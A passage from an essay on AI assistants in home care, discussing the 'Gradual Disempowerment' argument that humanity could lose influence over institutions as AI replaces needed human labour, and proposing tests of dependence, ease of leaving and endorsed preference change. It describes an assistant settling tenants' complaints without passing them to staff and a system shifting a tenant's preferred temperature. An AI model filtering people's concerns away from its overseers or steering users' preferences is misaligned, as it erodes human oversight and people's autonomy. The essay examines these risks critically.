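Changes in individual homes may also weaken people's influence outside them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any sudden takeover by AI. Institutions respond to people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives people influence, because workers can strike and officials can refuse orders. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, institutions need people less, and people lose some of that influence. Competition penalises companies and states that hold back from using AI this way. Losses of influence in one area can also spread to others, as when a company spends its profits from automation on lobbying for rules that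 suit it.

Care for the tenant could change in this way without anybody intending harm. A care service installs sensors and halves its home visits. Software then summarises the readings, so fewer staff read them. Tenants complain to an assistant, which resolves most complaints without passing them on. Each step saves money and may work well. But after ten years, nobody at the service has seen the damp in the tenant's bedroom or depends on his goodwill.

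One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that ordinary people in rich countries gained political power over the same period that machines replaced most farm workers there. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that those workers moved to factories and offices that still needed them, whereas their argument concerns AI that could do that work too.

Pensioners are a better counterexample, because they have influence in many democracies although few employers need their labour. They vote in large numbers, and the law protects their savings. This shows that legal and political rights can protect people who do not work. But those rights depend on enforcement by officials and courts, and AI may come to do much of that work.

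AI may also give more influence to people who now have little. An assistant could help the tenant read his lease, find the rule his landlord has broken and write to the council. But it would need to serve the tenant, and the supplier that profits from the landlord's contract might not offer an assistant that does.

The argument is persuasive about the influence people have from being needed. Studies of homes cannot settle its larger claim, that the loss of influence could become permanent and threaten humanity's survival, because that depends on how capable AI becomes and how institutions respond. A care service could meanwhile preserve some of the tenants' influence by guaranteeing each a regular visit from someone with the authority to change their care.

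### How to tell whether the relationship is a good one

Hours of use and numbers of overrides are easy to count, but neither separates benefit from dependence. Three other measures would reveal more.

The first measure is how well people manage with the system off. Before installing the assistant, the supplier could record whether the tenant can keep his bedroom at 18 degrees, lock up at night and reach help. A year later, it could switch off the heating and lighting automation for a weekend, with the fall sensor still on and a neighbour on call, and repeat the tests. An older man may manage less well after a year anyway, so the supplier would also need results from similar people without the assistant. The warning sign is that people who have used the system manage worse without it than people who never had it. A poor result with the system off doesn't by itself show that the system is harmful,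 since people also see badly without glasses that help them.

Ease of leaving is simpler to test. An inspector could unplug the internet connection and count how many functions still work, then close the account and record the cost, the hours of work and the data lost. If only three of ten functions still work, the household depends heavily on the supplier. The inspector should try this with the tenant as well as with the daughter who set everything up, because he may be unable to leave a system that she can leave in an hour.

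The hardest thing to measure is whether people endorse the ways they have changed. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes that AI in virtual and augmented reality should preserve a person's right to endorse, contest and override, and should build people's abilities without replacing their judgement. This conceptual framework still needs testing, but the principle suits homes too. Pesch and colleagues give a reason not to rely on satisfaction alone. One meaning of autonomy is forming your own view of what is valuable and living by it, and a manipulated person may act for reasons that are not really their own.

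The woman upstairs might say after a year that 19.75 degrees suits her. Her answer is some evidence of what she wants, but her preference may have shifted simply because she had no warmer room to compare it with. To test this fairly, the supplier could tell her that she first wanted 22 and then give her two weeks at each temperature. The second temperature would have an advantage because she would have just got used to it, so a supplier testing many homes should randomize the order. She should also know what each setting costs and who pays. If she then chooses 19.75, the change in preference is her own, but if she chooses 22, the system should return to 22, even if she has not touched the dial for months.
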